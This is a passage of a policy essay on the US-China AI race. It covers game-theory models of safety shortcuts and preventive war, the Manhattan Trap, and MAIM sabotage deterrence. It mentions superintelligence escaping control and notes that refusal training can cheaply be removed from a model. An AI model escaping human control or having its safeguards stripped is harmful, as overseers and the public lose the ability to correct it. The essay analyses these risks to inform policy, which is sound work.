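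Some safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect their models from theft, which could make spying harder. Chips that report their location would also help BIS find those smuggled into China.

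## Does racing for superiority make accidents and war more likely?

A developer that fears losing a race may cut back on safety work, and a government that fears losing may attack the country ahead of it. Formal models support both worries. In them, accidents are most likely when the rivals are almost level, and war is most likely when one is about to pull far ahead. A country trying to turn a narrow lead into dominance would therefore face the highest risk of accidents first and the highest risk of war later.

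### Trading safety for speed

In the best-known model of accidents, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability equal to that team's s, and otherwise there is a disaster.

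A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities, and that the best team is ahead of the second by a gap, D. The gap is in the same units as safety, so a D of 0.2 is the speed a team would gain by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing first place, which it can work out in four steps:

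1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D.
2. By overtaking, the second team gets a payoff of almost s − D, the probability that its less careful project works.
3. By holding back, it gets s(1 − e), because the leader's project works with probability s and the second team values that result at 1 − e.
4. Overtaking is worthwhile if s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

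The leader's safety can therefore be at most D/e, or 1 if D is larger than e. With D = 0.2 and e = 1, its safety is at most 0.2, so the chance of disaster is at least 80%. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the second team could win with a level just below 0.1, and it would do so because it gains nothing if the leader succeeds. With e = 0.5, the leader's safety can rise to 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60%.

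This is awkward for supporters of parity. If D is zero, the slightest hostility removes all safety and makes disaster certain. The result is so extreme because the smallest advantage in score decides the race. In reality, luck also matters, so dropping one more precaution would not guarantee victory. The general tendency for the closest rivals to face the most pressure to cut corners is more believable than this extreme case.

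The model supports Amodei's argument that a lead gives the leader room to be cautious, but only if the leader can gain that lead without making its rivals much more hostile. Suppose export controls and talk of victory widened the gap from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's maximum safety would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 despite its larger lead.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team dislikes every other equally. If enmity varies, then by the same reasoning each rival puts a separate limit on the leader's safety level. For example, an American competitor 0.05 behind the leader, with an enmity of 0.1, would limit the leader to a safety level of 0.5, while a Chinese competitor 0.3 behind, with an enmity of 1, would limit it to 0.3. A rival that is far behind can therefore reduce safety more than a close one if the leader is much more opposed to its winning.

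In the full model, chance determines each team's capability. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a race in which the largest possible advantage in capability would speed a team up as much as dropping every precaution.

| Number of teams | What each team knows | Risk of disaster if e = 1 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
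| 2 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |
| 5 | Nobody's capability | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | Only its own capability | 83% | 72% |
| 5 | Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% |

In this model, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. A team that knows it is just behind knows exactly how much safety to give up to get ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know its position may give up safety for no benefit. This is a second problem for parity, because rivals that want to keep a balance need to know how strong the others are.

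The teams would all be better off if they could agree to be careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the model to two companies with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities. Each wins half the time on average, and the winner's AI works only a third of the time, so each company's expected payoff is 1/6. If both were completely careful, it would be 1/2, but then either company could win by being slightly less careful than the other.

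### When the rivals move more than once

In Armstrong's model, each team chooses its level of safety once. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead divides the race into many rounds. Careful developers spend more in each round and move more slowly than careless ones. Only careless developers risk an accident, so patience can be worthwhile. If a careless company would finish first but had a 60% chance of ruining its own project, a careful rival would win more often than not. The assumption that an accident harms only the careless developer fits a faulty product that bankrupts its maker better than a superintelligence that escapes everyone's control.

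A large enough shared risk can also discourage racing. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies repeatedly choose how fast to advance while the level of AI that is safe to build gradually rises. If the risk of disaster is low, they can go on racing forever, but a high risk rules this out. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the companies to hold back, which reverses Armstrong's result about information. The difference makes sense because knowing that a rival is close tempts a company to overtake it in a single contest, while in a long one each company needs to see that the other is still holding back.

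The number of competitors matters in both kinds of model. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that dividing a fixed amount of industry resources among more companies shifts those resources towards speed.

People may not respond to danger the way these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, without knowing when the game would end. In a planned comparison of higher and lower levels of risk, the data did not support the difference the researchers expected. Participants' general willingness to take risks did not explain their choices either. Unsafe choices came from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind.

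The experiment may have missed an effect, and a game cannot reproduce the fear of a real catastrophe. But the results challenge the case for a large lead. In Armstrong's model, a team far enough behind stops trying to overtake, which allows the leader to be careful. In the experiment, participants tended to become less careful when they fell behind. If Chinese developers reacted the same way, tighter chip controls could give American companies time for safety work while making Chinese AI more dangerous.

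Racing can also undermine safety in ways these models omit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing makes it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research and encourages secrecy, which limits public debate about the risks.

### Why a declining state might attack

War destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over, so they could usually both do better by agreeing on a division that reflects who would win. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that they sometimes fight anyway because a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour today's bargain once it has the power to demand more. Its declining rival may therefore prefer to attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

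A simplified version with two periods shows the logic. Two states dispute something worth 1 in each period. If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability p and the winner keeps everything in both periods. By the second period its chance of winning will have fallen by d, to p − d. War costs it c per period. Its two options are worth:

fighting now = 2(p − c)

waiting = 1 + (p − d − c)

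The 1 is the most its rival can offer today, which is everything. The rest is the least the rival must offer later to make fighting pointless. The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more, which simplifies to:

p + d > 1 + c

| Situation | p | d | c | Value of fighting | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large loss of power | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | Attack |
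| Small loss of power | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | Peace |
| Large loss of power, costlier war | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | Peace |

In the first case, the declining state attacks even though its rival is willing to hand over everything the rival has today. To accept peace, the declining state would also need a share of future gains, and it knows it will be too weak to collect that share.

Nuclear weapons keep the peace in this model by raising c, the share of what is at stake that war would destroy. The effect is stronger in Powell's own version, which has no final period. If war would destroy a fifth, a patient state attacks when it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, its chance would have to fall by more than 100 points, which is impossible.

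But an attack on a data centre need not become a nuclear war, so the attacker weighs the expected cost. Suppose a limited attack itself costs 0.05 and a nuclear war would cost 2, or twice the value of what is in dispute. With a 5% chance of escalation, c is 0.15 and the state in the first row of the table still attacks, but with a 10% chance, c is 0.25 and it stays at peace. Its decision depends on a small difference in the probability of escalation, which no government could estimate precisely.

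An advantage to striking first has a similar effect, because a state that waits gives its rival the chance to attack first. Patient states could reach a stable bargain only if war would destroy at least a sixth of everything at stake, assuming that attacking first raised either side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and being attacked first lowered it by the same amount. Cyberweapons might create such an advantage if they work best against an unprepared opponent.

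The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate its rival for each small loss as it happens. A sudden leap leaves no time for this, so the fast, well-hidden improvements most likely to make a lead decisive are also the most likely to start a war. Better information does not always reduce the risk. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain that no acceptable concession would satisfy Hitler. A hotline or an exchange of test results could calm a government that had overestimated the American lead, but alarm one that had underestimated it.

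### The Manhattan Trap

Powell's argument is most troubling for people who expect superintelligence to be decisive. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two beliefs that they think anyone who wants a race to superintelligence must hold. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational, understand this and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman do not try to prove either belief. They argue that if both are true, racing is self-defeating, because a country would have to survive three dangers to win:

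- **War.** If the United States were about to gain the power to defeat China despite its nuclear weapons, the Chinese government would have good reason to attack first. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.
- **Loss of control.** An AI strong enough to overwhelm every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. It would also have to improve very quickly to outpace every rival, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it.
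- **Concentration of power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A project that was hurried and secret would give the public little chance to restrain them.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing and the leader would not need to either. The leader might keep the project secret, but its data centres, energy use and staff would be hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves no time to spare for safety. Spying could keep the race close, so a project that leaks may be less likely to provoke an attack than a perfectly secure one.

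Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should expect to do better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each country enough confidence to hold back.

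The conclusion depends on the high value given to mutual restraint. If it were worth only 3, each country would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. If winning alone were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side chooses rationally but both end up worse off than if they had held back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says the case for racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at a broad range of tasks, rests on this view, which it rejects. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, likewise call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state.

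The trap argument is a strong objection to a crash programme for superintelligence, but a weaker one to seeking a lead in AI generally. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a technological lead without racing to superintelligence. If AI improves gradually, rivals can keep up and have less reason to attack. The argument also depends on the belief that one side can win the race decisively, which someone like Sullivan does not hold, since he wants as large a lead as possible but expects the contest to have no end.

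### How likely is an attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three ways in which pressure to attack early could lead to war over AGI. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and much lower than a reader of Powell might expect. They also found that war to preserve a monopoly on AGI was more likely than war to prevent one.

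The second finding fits Powell's logic. A country that alone had AGI would be attacking from strength and would have a lot to lose once others caught up, while a country trying to prevent a monopoly would probably be attacking a stronger opponent. If this is right, Americans who want their country to win should worry about what a future president might do to keep the lead, as well as what China might do to stop the United States from winning.

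RAND also looked at which beliefs would make an attack more likely. According to Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for being first. Import AI describes this as a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining powerful AI to politicians could make war more likely, but keeping them uninformed would be hard to defend. When companies and officials say that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, they spread the beliefs that RAND found most dangerous.

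Patell and Guest note that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power, so a company could alarm Beijing without encouragement from Washington. Estimates of the danger vary widely, and Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low extreme and Hendrycks and colleagues' work at the high extreme. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty can make a threat seem more urgent, but may also make leaders unwilling to risk a war over a danger they cannot measure.

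War games offer more vivid but less reliable evidence. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which teams play governments and AI companies. The companies usually end up racing, and they often tell governments that safety is important while giving it a low priority internally. Governments that fall behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying its AI. According to Katzke and Futerman, the game's developers think a trailing state would probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty protected its independence from the winner.

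TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes an exercise with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The announcement reflects the moderator's expectations, which are much weaker evidence than a Chinese government's actual behavior. The real American controls, which began in 2022, have not led to an invasion, but they have never cut off every chip.

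*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, *Two Moonshots*, in which participants advised a simulated national security adviser during a crisis over AI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response. Such exercises can show how a crisis might escalate, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often real governments would order an attack, because the designers choose the crisis and the players risk nothing by attacking.

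### What if only one side slows down?

None of this proves that a country should slow down by itself. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* examines the trade-off between the benefit of being first and the risks of going faster. RAND explains in a newsletter that each country may push ahead because it fears that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage. The Lowy Institute calls the result a "suicide region", in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of losing.

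The rival might also be less careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most such projects have no chance of leading the field, but they would not stop just because a careful developer did.

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows why a government might race despite knowing the danger. In the example, the United States believes it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers any outcome of that to be as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival will race, because racing carries the lower risk.

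On the same numbers, restraint looks safer for humanity as a whole. If the United States held back, China would have to be more than 50% likely to lose control of its system before the total risk exceeded 10%. But this result depends mostly on the assumption that China would be only 20% likely to go ahead. If China were 90% likely to go ahead and 20% likely to lose control, American restraint would leave the world with an 18% risk. Building first would then look safer even to someone who had no preference between the two countries.

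That holds only if the American system prevented China from building its own. If it didn't, and the two projects were as likely to fail as before, the risk of at least one escaping control would be about 26%. The argument that racing can prevent an accident therefore depends on the winner being able to stop everyone else, which brings back the danger of war.

The chance that China goes ahead also depends partly on what the United States does. *Against racing to AGI* argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too. If so, American policy accounts for some of the 90%, and holding back would reduce it. It is hard to know by how much, because Chinese companies have commercial reasons to build better models regardless.

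A leader could slow down without falling behind if it delayed by no more than the length of its lead, as Amodei proposes, but it would need a reliable estimate of how long that lead is.

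## Can rivals keep a balance through deterrence and restraint?

People who want a balance in AI often start from the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union each learned to live with a rival that could destroy it. At first only the United States had nuclear weapons. Then it had far more than the Soviet Union, and the two governments did not write rough equality into their agreements until the 1970s.

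### From nuclear monopoly to parity

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from 1945 to August 1949 and brought less influence than one might expect. During it, communists backed by Moscow took power in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States had only about 50 bombs when the blockade began, and a threat to use them over deliveries of coal and flour would have been hard to believe. The bombs may still have helped, since Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city. A few public figures wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build a bomb, but President Truman never tried. His government also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. In the summer of 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one within weeks.

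A decade later the Americans made the opposite mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, US intelligence agencies predicted that it would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on closing this "missile gap", and the Americans armed themselves because they wrongly thought they were behind. By September 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The US government announced its own superiority a month later. Nikita Khrushchev knew he was behind, and many historians think the announcement contributed to his decision to take the huge risk of putting missiles in Cuba.

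Political scientists still disagree about whether nuclear superiority was useful. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), found that in crises between nuclear powers, the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. He reasons that this state would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run greater risks. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), studied more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to get another state to give something up. They found that nuclear powers succeeded no more often than other states.

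The two studies measure different things. A state can succeed in a crisis by keeping what it already has, but Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands for change. The Cuban missile crisis partly supports both studies. The Soviet Union had far fewer warheads than the United States and withdrew its missiles, but Kennedy secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. For AI, this history suggests that a lead is more likely to help a government protect itself than dictate terms.

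By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had built so many missiles that neither side could hope to escape retaliation. A 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based missiles at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The Americans could accept the smaller number because they had more bombers and more missiles with several warheads. Two years later the two governments agreed to limit each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers in total. In 1972 they had also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. A country that could shoot down most of its rival's missiles might dare to strike first, so each side was safer if both stayed vulnerable.

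### Where AI is different

A balance of this kind would be harder to keep in AI. Once a country can destroy its rival's main cities, more nuclear warheads add little, so both sides can stop at about the same point. Nobody knows of a similar point for AI. If better models help to build even better ones, rivals that are level now may not stay level in the next generation. Nuclear tests are also hard to hide. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the first Soviet test within days. An AI breakthrough leaves no such physical trace, and a data centre looks the same whether it is used for weapons design or civilian work.

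Nuclear deterrence also depends on weapons that survive an attack, whereas a large data centre is easy to find and hard to protect. But a country that loses its data centres still has its nuclear weapons, so rivals with very unequal AI capabilities could still be unable to conquer each other. The research institute LawAI argues that nuclear deterrence remains the most important element of the race to AGI, ahead of AGI itself. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon likewise expects that even a state with massive advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

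Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the same collection, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a balance in AI depends on both what the technology can do and what governments expect of it.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tried to monopolise the most powerful AI, its rivals would disable the project, using anything from covert interference to a physical attack. A state that expects this has little reason to try. The clearest trigger would be fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion.

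Hendrycks and colleagues think that major powers would behave roughly like this anyway, because none would watch quietly while a rival gained the means to destroy it. They also want governments to make the arrangement more stable. These are separate claims, as Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out, and MAIM could be a good forecast but bad advice. The threat works only under certain conditions:

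- Governments believe that a rival's superintelligence would endanger them.
- They can see an attempt to build it early enough to act.
- AI projects remain open to attack.
- The leader knows roughly what would provoke its rivals.
- An attack does limited damage, and the victim would sooner negotiate than go to war.

To help meet these conditions, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that rivals discuss what they would not tolerate, respond in steps from mild to severe, build data centres away from cities and develop ways to inspect each other's projects. They also advise against fortifying data centres so heavily that nobody could disable them. They support this advice by citing the ABM Treaty, under which both sides accepted vulnerability for the sake of stability.

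The parallel between MAIM and Cold War deterrence is weaker than it looks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the Cold War logic. Nuclear peace relied on neither side being able to strike first without retaliation, which the ABM Treaty helped to ensure, whereas MAIM relies on each side being able to strike first. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, accepts that the two arrangements differ. It says that MAIM has its own logic and only has to prevent the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

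#### Would the threat deter anyone?

Some critics doubt that sabotage costs enough to deter. A state whose project is disabled loses the project, but it would also lose the project by giving it up. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Let V be the value a government puts on success, L its loss if a rival disables the project, H the value of holding back, and q the chance that sabotage works. The government holds back if:

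(1 − q)·V − q·L < H

Suppose success is worth 10, a failed project means a loss of 1, and holding back is worth nothing. To deter the project, sabotage would have to work more than about 91% of the time. If the attacker added other punishments that raised the loss to 10, a 50% success rate would be enough, but those punishments would make war more likely. A weaker threat could also be enough if holding back were more attractive. If holding back were worth 5 because the rival did the same, and failure still meant a loss of 1, sabotage would have to work only about 45% of the time.

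The last case supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that deterrence could lead to cooperation, since states rarely accept limits that nobody can enforce. It also means MAIM depends on the attacker's restraint, because a government that sabotaged its rival while racing ahead would give the rival no reason to stop. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* describes a similar danger, a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth but each country does better by sabotaging the other.

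Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Such a rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down. It might also choose less dangerous methods if fully automated research were the most likely target of sabotage.

#### Could rivals see what was happening?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a government might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and conclude that it was building superintelligence. Or the government might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm, as American officials did before DeepSeek released R1. Research spread over many laboratories would be even harder to follow, and spies sent to measure a rival's progress could also steal its discoveries.

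Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for superintelligence were rare. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making one in any given year. Its opponent's spies notice 90% of real bids, but in 10% of the years without one, they mistake something harmless for a bid. In 1,000 such years, they would correctly identify 45 bids and raise 95 false alarms, so about two-thirds of their warnings would be wrong.

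This is a good reason to start with a mild response, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Hendrycks and Khoja add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would help. They expect the step from automated research to superintelligence to take months or years, which would leave time to check a warning. But a government that believed it had only weeks might skip the mild response, and AI Frontiers describes how each side might then attack because it expected the other to attack first.

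#### What would count as crossing the line?

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a dangerous AI advance is also harder to recognize than a nuclear attack. An incoming missile is unmistakable, but a developer can hand over research to AI gradually, and each step may look too small to justify a war. China could therefore tolerate every step until the developer had built superintelligence.

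Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would provoke nuclear retaliation, yet nobody has tested the limit by taking down its power grid. This is a fair point about extreme cases, but it helps less with gradual ones. A country that takes down a power grid knows it has done something drastic, while a company that automates another tenth of its research may consider that routine.

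They also say that early sabotage can show a rival what the attacker will not tolerate, and that MAIM works even if the victim doesn't know who attacked. It is hard for the same attack to be both anonymous and a warning. If China secretly sabotages a data centre, the victim learns nothing about China's limits and may blame a faulty cable. An attacker that wants to send a message has to reveal itself, at least in private, and so risk retaliation.

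#### Would an attack stay limited, or work at all?

In a 2018 policy document, the US said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, as Wildeford and Delaney note. China's leaders might decide that living with American superintelligence was less dangerous than risking such a response. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

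In an earlier critique with two RAND colleagues, Mazarr argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. A victim might also rebuild or move its work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI projects are easy to disrupt today because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in huge, hot buildings that are hard to put underground. Protecting them would take a lot of time and effort, which would make the project less competitive. They may be right for now, but AI projects could become harder to disrupt once someone invested in protecting them.

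MAIM also discourages some useful security. If Chinese government hackers can break into a data centre, others probably can too, so keeping it vulnerable could help criminals steal dangerous models. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep such models from terrorists, which is harder if data centres stay vulnerable.

Delaney estimates a roughly 25% chance that MAIM will slow AI by six months or more. He gets this by multiplying three figures: a 70% chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60% chance that China will then attack American AI development effectively enough to delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. But the second step already includes the delay, so his figures imply a 42% chance of the delay and a 25% chance that the United States also backs down. Raising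 each of the three figures by ten percentage points would lift the 25% to 39%, and lowering each by the same amount would cut it to 15%. These are one researcher's judgements, but they show that a threat can be plausible at every step and still be more likely to fail than to work.

### Surviving a rival's breakthrough

Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack on an AI project: protect the project so that the attack would fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the attacker. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies mainly on protection. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter new military uses of AI by its adversaries. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. A country that can do this does not need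 to launch its weapons as soon as it is warned of an attack.

Rideout is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however AGI develops, and to keep as many options as possible open for later. It is not meant to win the race or slow it down. Under Rideout, if a Chinese company made a breakthrough, the US government would look for ways to defend against the breakthrough's military uses instead of bombing the company. If China considered attacking American AI, it would find that losing a few data centres would not stop the work.

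Mazarr has a related proposal, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. It consists of four policies:

- The United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and avoid using new AI abilities to subjugate others.
- Each government keeps a close watch on AI progress abroad and on signs of misuse or loss of control.
- The United States keeps investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind.
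- Society prepares for attacks and accidents by strengthening infrastructure, cybersecurity and disaster recovery.

Mazarr considers the last of these the most important. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, so no country would suddenly gain power over everyone. New weapons would still need factories and new drugs would still need trials. On this view, the greater danger is a series of smaller emergencies, such as a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen, and sabotaging another country's data centres would do little to prevent them.

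Sudden progress in AI would weaken both proposals. The anonymous online review *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026) argues that a country relying on Rideout might only postpone its defeat if its rival's AI improved itself faster than anyone could respond. A state that had promised not to attack would then have to choose between breaking its promise and losing. Mazarr accepts that a single major threshold on the way to superintelligence would change his argument, although he expects resilience to soften the shock.

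Slow progress may not be as calming as he hopes, either. Sarah Kreps, in the collection that Mueller contributed to, thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody is sure what rivals can do or intend. She suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer, because everyone would agree sooner on what the technology meant. Miles Brundage, in the same book, replies that speed makes companies cut corners. Openness without speed would avoid both problems, but competition makes it hard to achieve.

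Resilience can also look threatening. If the United States moved its best models into fortified data centres, Chinese officials might think it was preparing a bid for dominance that nobody could stop. As with any shift in power, China would then have the strongest reason to attack before the work was finished. Fortifying American data centres does nothing to protect China. A country that is behind feels safer only if its own hospitals, power stations and nuclear command systems can survive whatever the leader builds.

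The leader therefore has some reason to welcome its rival's defences. It may even want to share ways of fixing software flaws, since a government that can keep its power grid running has less reason to panic about a foreign model. A US government seeking dominance would dislike this, because it could no longer exploit the flaws that China repaired.

### Promising not to use a lead

A leader could also try to convince its rivals that they would be safe even if it pulled far ahead. Patell and Guest examine how the United States might do this. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even with AI that would make it easy to do so. They think restraint would help protect the United States, because a frightened rival might start a war to stop it from gaining such power. The United States would keep its lead and give up only the option of destroying other states.

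Anyone can make a promise, so rivals look for evidence that the promise costs something. Scholars of international relations distinguish four kinds of costly signal:

| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | An expensive gesture of goodwill |
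| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | The running costs of a permanent programme |
| Reducible cost | Now, with money back if it keeps the promise | A deposit held by another country |

Sunk costs and instalment costs do little to show that a leader's promise of restraint is sincere. In an ordinary crisis, a government that sends troops shows that it cares, because one that was bluffing would be less willing to make that sacrifice. But an aggressive leader has more to gain from supremacy than a peaceful one, so it has even more reason to avoid a war on the way there and would make any sacrifice that a peaceful leader would make. A penalty for breaking the promise can work, but only if it is larger than what an aggressive government would gain by breaking it.

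Such a penalty is hard to design, partly because the balance of power could change. A trillion-dollar deposit would matter today, because it is about 3% of what the American economy produces in a year. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be about 0.3%. Embarrassment would matter less too, because a country with a decisive advantage would no longer need much help from others. American voters might not even object if their government broke a promise to an adversary and the country benefited.

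The second change is in intentions. A president who sincerely wants peace will leave office, and the next one may not. Even the same president may become more ambitious once victory is within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival refrains from war only if:

p ≤ c / V

Here p is the chance that the leader would turn aggressive after gaining its advantage, c is what the rival would lose in a preventive war, and V is what the rival would lose if the leader destroyed its independence. If V is 100 and c is 20, the rival accepts a p of up to 20%. If it trusts the leader's current president completely but sees a 25% chance that a successor will be aggressive, it attacks even though nobody has lied.

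This assumes that the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. If the rival thought there was only a 50% chance of that, its overall risk would be 12.5% and it would stay at peace. Patell and Guest put most of their hope in such uncertainty. A real government would not know whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States was about to gain one, or whether the United States would use it against others. The government might also expect to catch up after a few years, so the promise would only have to last that long.

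#### Removing the option

The most convincing promise the leader in AI can make is one it cannot break, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, the United States could build only AI systems that were unable to design overwhelming weapons, or that refused to help attack another country whatever their operators wanted. A rival that was sure of this would not have to fear that a new president would break the promise.

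Nobody can offer such a guarantee today. Developers cannot make their systems refuse reliably, and anyone with full access to a model can cheaply train it to stop refusing. The rival would also need proof that no secret system existed, which raises inspection problems much like those of an arms agreement. A system that never designed a weapon might still invent something that others could turn into one. It might also help build a successor without the same limits. A way to make AI behaviour permanent could prevent that, but it would be dangerous if the developer had made a mistake or someone chose the wrong rules.

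Some partial measures are available sooner. AI companies could write respect for other countries' independence into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could demand a say before the government used AI in a surprise attack. Rivals might doubt that this would bind a president, since the Trump administration held that it needed no approval from Congress to bomb Iran's nuclear facilities in 2025. New rules for AI weapons could also alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that the weapons were nearly ready.

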